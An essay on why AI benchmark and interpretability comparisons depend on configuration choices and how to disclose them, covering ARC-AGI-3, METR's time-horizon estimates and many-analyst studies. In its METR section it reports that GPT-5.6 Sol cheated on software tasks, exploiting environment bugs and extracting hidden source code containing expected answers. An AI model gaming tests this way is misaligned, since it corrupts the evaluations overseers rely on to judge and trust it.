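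Press coverage of the two scores varied. Buntz (2026) gave both in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Willison gave 99.9% first, then the harness and the lower score. TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's score from the Standard harness, an error TNW later pointed out.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores for its leaderboard, with each harness labelled.

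### Why the leading model changed in April

The scoring rule is another part of the protocol, and ARC Prize changed it three weeks after the March launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the original paper's table with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26%. In the April version, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%.

The benchmark rewards models for finishing a level in few actions. If a person needs $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, the April formula for the level's score is

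$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that it changed the baseline $h$ from the second-best person's number of actions to the median person's, because one lucky run could set the old baseline. It also raised the cap on each level's score from 1 to 1.15, so that one poor level would lower an otherwise excellent result by less.

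The new baseline can change the order of models because it raises some models' scores more than others. If the second-best person took 20 actions on a level, the median person 30 and the model 60, the model's score on that level rises from 11% to 25%. If both people took 20 actions, the score doesn't change. A model therefore gains most if it completed levels on which people's action counts varied a lot.

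This may explain why Opus overtook Gemini, but it doesn't easily explain GPT-5.4's lower score. Neither change can lower an existing run's score, since the median person never takes fewer actions than the second-best and the cap only went up. All four scores in the April table end in zero, which suggests that ARC Prize shortened them to one decimal place. Cutting off the second decimal would turn 0.26% into 0.2%, but ordinary rounding would give 0.3%. If ARC Prize didn't cut off the decimal, something besides the formula must have changed, such as the runs or the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 public games on the same day but doesn't mention the hidden ones.

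ARC Prize didn't mention the change of leader when it explained the rescoring. It put the net effect at about half a point for both people and AI, which doesn't match Gemini's gain of about 0.03 points. Scoring the original runs with both formulas would show how much of the change came from the formula.

The change of leader means little in any case. The leaderboard scores come from 55 hidden games, and the first level of a five-level game counts for one fifteenth of that game's score. Finishing that level in one game at human efficiency therefore adds $100/(15 \times 55) \approx 0.12$ points to the total, which is more than Opus's lead of 0.10. With a single run for each model, Opus and Gemini were effectively tied, as were the leaders in March.

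A fixed baseline makes models comparable with each other, but the choice of baseline matters more when models are compared with people. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that humans score 100%, but a game qualified for the benchmark if as few as two of about ten testers solved it. Two of twelve people solved one of the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so 100% is not an ordinary person's score.

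### When to fix and when to vary

When the research question determines which option is right, researchers should fix that option. For example, a company that will run a model with retained reasoning should test it that way. If the options answer different questions, researchers should fix one configuration for each question and keep the results separate, as ARC Prize now does. If nobody knows which option is right, researchers should vary the choice, at least when the claim is meant to hold beyond one configuration.

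When a choice could plausibly reverse the result, it is best to name a main configuration and a set of alternatives in advance, then run them all. Naming them in advance prevents researchers from selecting a configuration by its result, and running them all tests how far the conclusion depends on the setting. Mahale's registered grid shows that pre-registration can cover a whole set of configurations.

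A large leaderboard may not be able to test every model in every configuration. With 30 models and ten configurations, that takes 300 runs. Testing every model in the main configuration and only the top three in the other nine takes 57 runs, but this would miss a model that ranks low because the main configuration doesn't suit it, which was OpenAI's complaint about Sol. Testing three more models, drawn at random from the other 27, in all ten configurations would bring the total to 84 runs and give some chance of noticing the problem.

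## What a report should say

Readers of a comparison need to know which configurations the researchers ran and whether the winner changes between them. For each unresolved choice that could plausibly affect the result, the researchers should state:

1. the choice itself
2. the defensible options, with a source for each
3. why nobody has settled it (the right answer is unknown, or the options answer different questions)
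4. which options they ran, including runs that failed
5. the result under each option, with its uncertainty
6. any configuration in which the winner changes
7. whether they picked their main configuration before seeing results

Their conclusion should be no stronger than these results support, so if the winner changes they should make a conditional claim.

### One comparison, reported twice

The invented comparison of methods A and B has two scoring rules, zero or five solved examples in the prompt, and two wordings of the instructions. Suppose the test has 2,000 arithmetic questions, and only one method is right on about a fifth of them. The standard error of a lead is then roughly $\sqrt{0.2/2000}$, or one percentage point, so a 95% interval extends about two points on either side.

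A researcher who reports only the best setting might write:

> Method A outperforms method B at arithmetic, answering 83% of questions correctly against 72%. We gave both methods five solved examples and accepted any correct number.

A full disclosure could read:

> *Abstract.* Whether method A or method B does better at arithmetic depends on the scoring rule. A leads by 1 to 11 points when any correct number counts, and B leads by 1 to 3 points when the format must also match the answer key. Leads under 2 points are within sampling error.
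>
> *Main text.* We found no agreed practice for the scoring rule, the number of solved examples or the wording of the instructions. Published harnesses use both lenient scoring, which accepts any correct number, and strict scoring, which also requires the right format. The two rules measure different things, so we do not average over them. Earlier studies use either no solved examples or five, and we know of no evidence that one measures arithmetic better. We wrote two wordings of the instructions. We ran all eight combinations and no others. Before the first run, we registered lenient scoring, no examples and wording 1 as our main configuration because they are the defaults of the harness we used.
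>
> | A's lead, in points (±2) | No examples, wording 1 | No examples, wording 2 | Five examples, wording 1 | Five examples, wording 2 |
> |---|---|---|---|---|
> | Lenient scoring | +3 (main) | +1 | +11 | +9 |
> | Strict scoring | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
>
> A gave the right number more often with three of the four prompts, and the difference on the fourth was within sampling error. Under strict scoring, B did better with wording 2, and the differences with wording 1 were within sampling error. We do not claim that either method is better at arithmetic in general.

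The short version is accurate, except perhaps for the word "outperforms", but even a careful reader couldn't learn from it that B wins under strict scoring. The full version includes that result in the abstract because it changes which method some people should use.

The main result is now a 3-point lead instead of an 11-point lead, because the researcher chose that configuration in advance rather than picking the one with the largest lead. The table still includes the 11-point lead for anyone who plans to use five examples.

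The words "and no others" are easy to leave out, but only the researcher knows whether they are true. Without them, the eight results could be the best eight of eighty. The error bars also matter because they reduce three of the eight leads to ties, leaving A clearly ahead in three configurations and B in two.

Finally, the full version explains why it gives no average. A's average lead of 2 points would hide that the two scoring rules favour different methods.

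### Abstract, main text or appendix

The abstract should state any methodological choice that changes the winner. If only the margin changes, the abstract should give the range of margins. If the winner stays the same and the margin barely changes, a phrase such as "in all eight configurations" is enough.

The main text should explain the choices and show the results that support or contradict the headline claim, using a specification curve if a table would be too large. The appendix can hold the exact prompts, software versions, full grid, failed runs and excluded combinations.

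The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) has a similar rule. Its formatting instructions call the appendix "optional reading" for reviewers and tell authors to keep critical experiments that support the main claims out of it. A result that reverses the main claim is at least as critical, so it should also be in the main text.

### How METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol

A real disclosure of this kind comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It fits a curve to the model's results:

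$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

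| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

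The three rules for scoring cheating partly measure different things. Someone who wants to know how much Sol gets done legitimately should count cheating as failure. None of the rules directly shows what Sol could do without cheating, because nobody knows how the attempts in which it cheated would otherwise have gone. Discarding those attempts assumes Sol would have done about as well on them as on its other attempts at similar tasks. It also leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative.

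METR's conclusion fits this uncertainty. It believes Sol is not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, but bases this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, not on the horizon. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its legal and communications teams had to approve the post. METR discloses this and says the review did not change its conclusions.

The post doesn't give the rate of cheating, so readers can't judge how much depends on borderline cases. The wording of prompts and tasks is another unresolved choice. METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats, but the post gives no results for other wordings.

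News outlets reported the condition along with the number. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stated the dependence in its headline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave the range and METR's doubts about it.

### Refitting the time-horizon model

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its horizons depend on the statistical model. The note followed the discovery of a mistake, an extra penalty term that made every curve too shallow. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried alternatives that seemed as reasonable as the standard method.

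| Alternative | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Other shapes for the success curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the estimated task lengths | Down about 30% for leading models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
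| Stop giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks | Under 10% |

Opus 4.6's horizon estimate changed most because it was closest to the limit of what the suite can measure. The estimate was about 12 hours, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on where the model's success rate falls.

Most of the alternatives gave results within the confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR thinks the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. The suite has only about 230 tasks, and the result depends heavily on which kinds of task are common at each length. The intervals already reflect this, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts.

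The alternatives still matter when their results stay inside the interval. Nearly all of them lower the recent 50% horizons, so the published figures are more likely to be too high than too low, and an interval alone wouldn't show this. The effects can also add up. Using only private tasks and correcting for errors in task length lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 5.1 and 5.6, depending on the curve. This combined result may fall outside the interval even if the result of each change alone does not.

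It may be possible to settle whether to fit a separate slope $\beta$ for each model, as METR's standard method does, or one slope for all models. The single slope better predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which METR reported even though it counts against the standard method. With a single slope, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over eight hours, calculated from METR's figures.

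The later figures for Sol, 11.3 hours and 270 hours, are not guaranteed to be lower and upper limits on what it could do honestly, even though the first counts every cheating attempt as a failure and the second counts every one as a success. The note shows that more successes can produce a shorter horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

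The March alternatives mostly stayed within the confidence intervals, but in June, counting Sol's cheating as success raised the estimate from 11.3 hours to over 270. The upper limit of the interval around the first estimate was 40 hours. A confidence interval covers only the sources of variation used to calculate it, and METR's does not include the choice of scoring rule.

### What conferences and checklists require

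NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification. They should state important assumptions in the abstract or introduction, explain how they chose their settings, and identify the source of variation behind their error bars. They should also disclose whether the project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example for failed runs. In its guidance on limitations, NeurIPS adds that empirical results "often depend on implicit assumptions, which should be articulated". ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for conferences on language processing, uses the same wording.

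These rules would make selective reporting harder, but they don't explicitly require researchers to report results from other configurations. The researcher who published only the 11-point lead could describe the prompt, add an error bar and disclose the extra computing without revealing the other seven results. A strict reviewer might call lenient scoring an implicit assumption, but someone who used it by default may not have noticed it.

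NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a 2021 conference on language processing, is older but more specific about results that involve multiple experiments. For any such result, it requires the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the method of choosing settings, the criterion for selecting among them, and summary statistics. Its example is tuning, but the same requirements would work for prompts and scoring rules.

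The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track also give authors a reason to look for reversals. A paper can count as original for showing that different evaluation assumptions lead to different conclusions, even if it doesn't beat a baseline.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for scientists in any field who use machine learning to support a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers agreed on its 32 items. Among other things, authors have to give reasons for excluding data, list every transformation of the data and describe all the models they trained. Describing all the models helps prevent selective reporting, because it covers the models that did badly as well as the one behind the main result.

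Kapoor and colleagues designed the list to prevent known errors, and they avoid taking sides in open methodological debates. They also exclude research on machine learning methods themselves, although they think some items could help there. Most comparisons between models or probes are therefore outside the list's scope.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter rule for interpretability papers that make causal claims, such as the claim that a circuit produces a behaviour. Such a claim follows from an experiment only if certain conditions hold, which they call identification assumptions. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the intervention doesn't switch on a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. A high faithfulness score doesn't test this assumption, because the effect could have travelled through that pathway.

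Under their proposal, authors would:

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal
2. name the strategy that supports it
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section
4. test them, show how the conclusion changes if they are false, or say what finding would count against them
5. discuss what would follow if the main assumptions failed

Lin and Liu's introduction requires the fourth step for at least one core assumption, but their detailed protocol requires it for every one.

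Stating an assumption is different from reporting an unresolved choice, and a good paper needs both. If patching can switch on an inactive pathway, that might explain a disagreement between two ablation methods, but running both methods shows whether they disagree. Lin and Liu's rule would allow running the second method as a sensitivity analysis but wouldn't require it.

#### The audits

Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so partly. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately rather than at random, and only one person coded them, so these counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

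In a second audit, two coders checked 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they read only the titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders didn't read full papers but still describe the absence of these sections as the robust finding. Because the result was almost guaranteed, it adds little to the first audit, which did search the main text. A third audit, in which an author coded 20 of the same 30 abstracts, has the same problem.

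The two coders also often disagreed on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. They agreed on 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance (kappa = 0.26). When Lin and Liu later compared another set of codes for the same 30 papers with the settled codes, kappa was 0.08.

Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their proposal, since a clear statement of assumptions would be easy to recognise. That is possible, but the coding rule may have been vague, or the abstracts too short to judge. They could test their explanation by giving coders full papers, some with a labelled section on assumptions and some without, and checking whether the coders agree more often on the first group.

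Their count of papers that treated a measure as causal support also depended on an unresolved choice. They report both results: 19 of 30 if they settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 of 30 if they didn't.

### Objections to full disclosure

#### It takes too much space

In the invented example, the full abstract is about 40 words longer than the claim it replaces, and the main text needs one more paragraph and a small table. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages but doesn't limit appendices, so a large grid can go in an appendix without displacing anything. Limited space is a reason not to explain every choice in the main text, but it is a weaker reason not to name the choice that reverses the result.

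#### It costs too much

Reporting runs that researchers have already done takes almost no extra work. Running more can be expensive, but some choices apply only after the model has produced its answers, so researchers can vary them without new runs. The eight configurations in the invented example need only four sets of answers, because the researcher can score each set under both rules. METR likewise needed no new model runs to refit its curves.

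If researchers can't afford a new run, they can name the untested option and limit their claim to what they tested. Similarly, the NeurIPS checklist lists the cost of computing as an acceptable reason for not reporting error bars.

#### There are too many choices to list

Twenty choices with two options each give over a million configurations. Researchers can begin by changing one choice at a time from the main configuration, which takes 21 runs. In the invented example, A leads by 3 points in the main configuration. Changing the scoring rule puts A behind by 1 point, adding examples raises its lead to 11, and changing the wording lowers it to 1. The scoring rule and the examples affect the result most, so they are worth testing in a full grid.

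This method can miss choices that matter only in combination, so researchers should say that they used it. They could also reasonably include any choice that changed the winner in earlier studies.

A report can list the choices that had little effect in a single sentence. For example, METR's March note explains the main sources of uncertainty one by one and briefly lists the changes that moved time horizons by less than 10%.

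#### The important choice can disappear among trivial ones

This is the most serious of the four objections, because a researcher could satisfy a demand for completeness with a table of forty choices and leave the reversal in row 31, where readers could miss it. A pass mark such as Mahale's filability rule wouldn't solve this, because a claim can hold in nine configurations out of ten and fail in the one that most people use.

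Researchers can sort the methodological choices by how much each one changes the lead, mark those that change the winner by more than the error, and name the marked choices in the abstract. Following these steps in a fixed order leaves less room to dismiss an inconvenient choice as unimportant.

Vague wording can hide a choice just as well. "Results may depend on the prompt" would fit almost any paper on language models, but readers can check a specific finding such as "B leads when the format must match." Lin and Liu expect some authors to write boilerplate and want reviewers to tell it apart from real disclosure.

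### Choices that come to light after publication

Researchers can't disclose a choice they didn't know they were making. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes continuous review partly for this reason. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform after a paper appears. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would track which claims depend on which assumptions and experiments.

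In the main example, two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn a mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

They also describe an invented audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. An earlier study used activation patching to find the components responsible for the flags, and measured success by the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors reproduce the results, then recalculate them using the difference in logits between "urgent" and "non-urgent". By this measure, several components that had looked important have little effect or a negative one.

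For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a probability of 30% each, and patching a component raises both to 40%. The probability of "urgent" rises by 10 percentage points, but the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, stays at zero. Patching the component made the model more likely to use one of the two labels, but didn't change how likely they were relative to each other.

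The study made a mistake in using probability to support a claim about how the model decides between the labels. The researchers could have described their metric perfectly and still missed this. The auditors found it only because they could rerun the experiment, which is why Lan and colleagues want researchers to publish their interventions, thresholds, data and code in a form that lets others recompute the results. For benchmarks, saved model outputs would also help, since anyone could then apply a new scoring rule.

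Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines for interpretability that the community can keep revising. This is their reply to researchers who may think it is too early to set standards, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as still evolving. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

The proposal is untested. The platform depends on active users, and Lan and colleagues hadn't yet recruited any. Checking other people's work also brings researchers less credit than publishing something new, and it is unclear whether public reviewing profiles, one of the proposed incentives, would change that. Authors can publish their code and outputs without waiting for such a platform.

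## What disclosure does to credibility and replication

Full disclosure makes a comparison more informative, but it doesn't always make the result more believable. If an author discloses that a method won in only five of ten configurations, readers have good reason to doubt that it is better at all. Knowing whether readers and reviewers actually respond this way requires evidence about their behavior.

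### When a disclosed result deserves more belief

A reader who reasons correctly can't expect disclosure to raise their belief on average. Let $H$ be the claim that method A is generally better, and let $r$ be a possible full report. Then

$$P(H) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(H \mid r)$$

so the reports that lower the reader's belief have to balance the ones that raise it.

In the earlier example of ten independent settings, A wins each setting 90% of the time if it is generally better and 50% of the time if it isn't. A reader who starts at even odds should expect eight or more wins about 49% of the time, and those results raise the probability that A is generally better to 94% on average. Seven or fewer wins lower it to 7% on average. If the author had reported only one win, picked after seeing the results, the reader would have stayed at about 50% in both cases. Disclosure therefore helps authors if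 their results are robust and hurts them if not.

An author with a fragile result can still make a credible claim by narrowing it. "A wins under lenient scoring" is at least as likely to be true as "A wins under both scoring rules", because the second claim includes the first. But the narrower claim doesn't help someone who needs strict scoring.

### Why silence should count as bad news

An argument from economics implies that authors will disclose even if no rule requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good news and bad news*, developed it for people who know more than those they deal with, such as sellers who know the quality of their goods.

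Suppose an author has published one win for method A and has also run ten other configurations. Readers know about the extra runs but not their results, and consider every number of wins from zero to ten equally likely. Disclosing the results takes no effort, whatever the author discloses is true, and the author wants readers to assume as many wins as possible.

1. If every author stays silent, readers assume the average, which is five wins. Authors with six or more wins gain by disclosing them.
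2. Silence now means zero to five wins, with an average of 2.5, so authors with three, four or five wins disclose too.
3. Silence now means zero to two wins, with an average of one, so authors with two wins disclose.
4. Silence now means zero or one, so authors with one win disclose.

Only authors with no wins are left, and readers can safely treat silence as the worst possible news.

The argument breaks down when readers don't know whether the author ran the other configurations. Let $q$ be the share of authors who ran them. The remaining authors have nothing to disclose, and readers still expect their methods to average five wins. If $m$ is the number of wins that readers infer from silence, then

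$$m = \frac{5(1-q) + q\sum_{w \le m} w/11}{(1-q) + q\,N(m)/11}$$

where $w$ is a possible number of wins and $N(m)$ counts the possibilities that are no higher than $m$. An author who has run the configurations stays silent if $w$ is below $m$.

| Authors who ran the other configurations | Authors among them who stay silent | Wins that readers infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Those with no wins | 0 |
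| 90% | Those with 0 to 2 wins | 2.2 |
| 50% | Those with 0 to 4 wins | 4.1 |
| 10% | Those with 0 to 4 wins | 4.9 |

Even if nine in ten authors ran every configuration, those with the worst results could leave them out and look the same as authors who never checked. In machine learning, readers usually don't know this proportion, $q$, and may not know which configurations exist.

The argument also assumes that readers are suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a simple game in which one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted these reactions accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected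 the other player to be more trusting.

An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Readers of papers need the same help, because they rarely learn what an author left out.

### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Authors may worry that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. The evidence suggests that the cost is small if they use numbers.

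*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which a total of 4,249 people read short texts containing a statistic. In the first experiment, one group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

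Across the four experiments, a numeric range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and hardly changed trust in its source (a drop of 0.03). The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. In another test with 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website, a range made the unemployment rate seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

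In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found that reporting a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in the source. Earlier results were more mixed. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as the opposite.

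These findings support reporting "A leads by 1 to 11 points" rather than "results may vary with the prompt". But readers may not notice how wide the range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, people's sense of the number's uncertainty didn't change significantly. Their participants had no context for judging the width, so an author should probably say whether a 10-point range is large for the benchmark.

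None of these experiments tested peer reviewers or machine learning researchers, and none showed people a result that changes direction with a setting. They therefore don't show whether a reviewer will reward an author for disclosing a reversal or reject the paper for being inconclusive. A simple, direct test would randomly assign each reviewer one of two versions of the same paper, only one of which discloses the reversal, and compare the scores.

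### A disclosure that made advice worse

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

The 147 participants were students. Estimators briefly saw jars of coins from a distance and guessed their value, with help from advisers who had examined the jars closely. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one group, estimators learned that their advisers had this conflict of interest.

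| | Same incentives | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Cain suggests two reasons why disclosure led to more exaggeration. Advisers may have inflated their advice because they expected estimators to discount it, or they may have felt less guilty about exaggerating because they had given a warning.

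The harm to estimators is harder to interpret. With the conflict disclosed, the average guess was almost exactly right, so the larger errors must have come from some guesses being too high and others too low. People tended to undervalue the jars, and inflated advice partly corrected for this.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using house prices, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. Cain reports similar effects on what participants earned.

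Disclosing a motive is different from disclosing results. The estimators learned that the advice might be too high but not by how much, whereas a table of configurations shows readers the results under the other choices. A vague warning such as "results may depend on the prompt" is closer to what the estimators were told. An author who has put that warning in an appendix might feel free to make a bolder claim in the abstract, although these experiments didn't test that.

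Cain and Moore also tested whether warnings help people ignore a misleading number. They gave 112 students suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low, with a note about where the suggestion came from. Some students read an explicit warning that the source wanted them to answer too high. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, but the notes had no significant effect. This is another reason to choose the headline figure in advance, because readers may remain influenced by an 11-point lead even after reading the condition attached to it.

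Researchers disagree about how often disclosing a conflict of interest backfires. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that some experiments found perverse effects, while others suggest that feedback, sanctions and norms reduce them. They argue that disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious.

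### Failed replication or a different question

Repeating an experiment under a different configuration tests a different claim, so the result can't by itself refute the original. When a paper states the configuration its claim depends on, readers can tell a failed replication from a mismatch between configurations.

Suppose one lab reports that A beats B by nine points under lenient scoring. A second lab tests both methods on enough new questions to measure the lead to within two points. The table gives every combination of result and scoring rule, and the last column shows what happens if the first lab never named its rule.

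| Second lab's result | Lenient scoring (same rule) | Strict scoring (different rule) | First lab's rule unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads | The claim replicates, though the size of the lead may differ | The claim is untested, but A also wins under strict scoring | A replication, or a new result on another question |
| Tie | The nine-point lead fails to replicate | The claim is untested, and the lead doesn't extend to strict scoring | A failure or a mismatch |
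| B leads | The claim fails to replicate | The claim is untested, and the scoring rule may reverse the winner | A failure or a mismatch |

In the middle column, the second lab can still test the original claim by scoring its saved answers again with the lenient rule.

Leaving out the rule also makes a contrary result much less informative. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that A really wins in the first lab's configuration. If it does, a repeat with the same rule will show A ahead 95% of the time; if not, either method is equally likely to come out ahead. A win for B in such a repeat has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which should lower the reader's confidence from 80% to 29%.

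Now suppose that the first lab didn't state its rule, so the second lab has only a 50% chance of matching it, and that B always wins under the other rule. The likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.7$$

and confidence falls only to 74%. The second lab did the same work, but the missing sentence in the first paper made its result almost worthless as a check on the claim.

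Conditional claims can also let authors excuse any failed replication by pointing to some small difference between the experiments and saying that the original claim never covered it. This excuse is much weaker if the original paper listed its conditions and the second lab met them. An author who then blames an unlisted difference is making a new claim, which needs its own test. Authors could also protect themselves by making the conditions very narrow, but few readers would be interested in a claim that covers only one wording of one prompt.

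Naming the configuration doesn't remove chance either. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, several teams repeated an experiment on hearing under a registered plan. The teams with the strongest and weakest effects differed so much that, working alone, they might have reached opposite conclusions. The paper acknowledges that picking the two extremes exaggerates the difference, but one small failed replication clearly doesn't settle the question.

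### Seventy teams with the same brain scans

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and asked them to test the same hypotheses with their usual methods, to find out how much conclusions vary between teams. The scans came from 108 people making risky decisions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task.

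Poldrack, one of the researchers, reports that for five of the nine hypotheses, between 20% and 40% of the 70 teams found a positive result. The flip rate for these hypotheses, meaning the chance that two randomly chosen teams disagree, is therefore between 0.32 and 0.49. If a journal had published one team's answer and another team had checked it with its own methods, they would have disagreed that often, even though both used the same data and neither committed fraud.

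These rates probably overstate how much the analyses differed, because a small difference in statistical evidence can lead to opposite yes-or-no conclusions. They still describe what happens when papers report only whether an effect was significant.

Studies in other fields have found similar results. Of 29 teams that examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, which gives a flip rate of 0.44. Such studies take a lot of work. One in finance involved 164 teams and about 27 person-years.

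### AI agents as the analysts

Researchers have repeated this design with AI agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude agents independently tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

The agents disagreed for reasons that are easy to identify. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, since the value of trades can grow while the number of shares falls, so choosing between dollars and shares is a different-question choice. The agents also considered fewer options than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the method that 58% of the human finance teams had chosen, although Gao and Xiao say that their instructions may have encouraged this.

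Written reviews from other AI agents hardly changed the spread of the results. The spread shrank sharply within some types of measure after the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between analysts who have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right method.

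The dollar and share results answer different questions, but specifying the question doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told agents exactly which quantity to estimate in each of three datasets, including the one on referees. An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, and the conclusions of the accepted runs still conflicted.

The agents' conclusions also depended on their instructions. Agents told that the hypothesis was implausible supported it 34 to 66 percentage points less often, depending on the dataset, than agents explicitly encouraged to search for supporting results. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect. The audit narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Bertran and colleagues conclude that authors should publish their prompts along with their code and data.

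*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data, although it covered only one task and the agents could not revise their code.

Bertran and colleagues also tested the effect of documentation by giving agents one human team's written method from the referee study and letting them depart from it where they saw fit. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. This is direct evidence that a documented configuration can make a result repeatable, but it comes from one method on one dataset.

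Documentation will probably never be complete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from agents' analyses didn't fit their fixed list of categories. At least one of these unlisted choices changed a conclusion, and a form with a box for each known choice would have left it out.

### Who pays for disclosure

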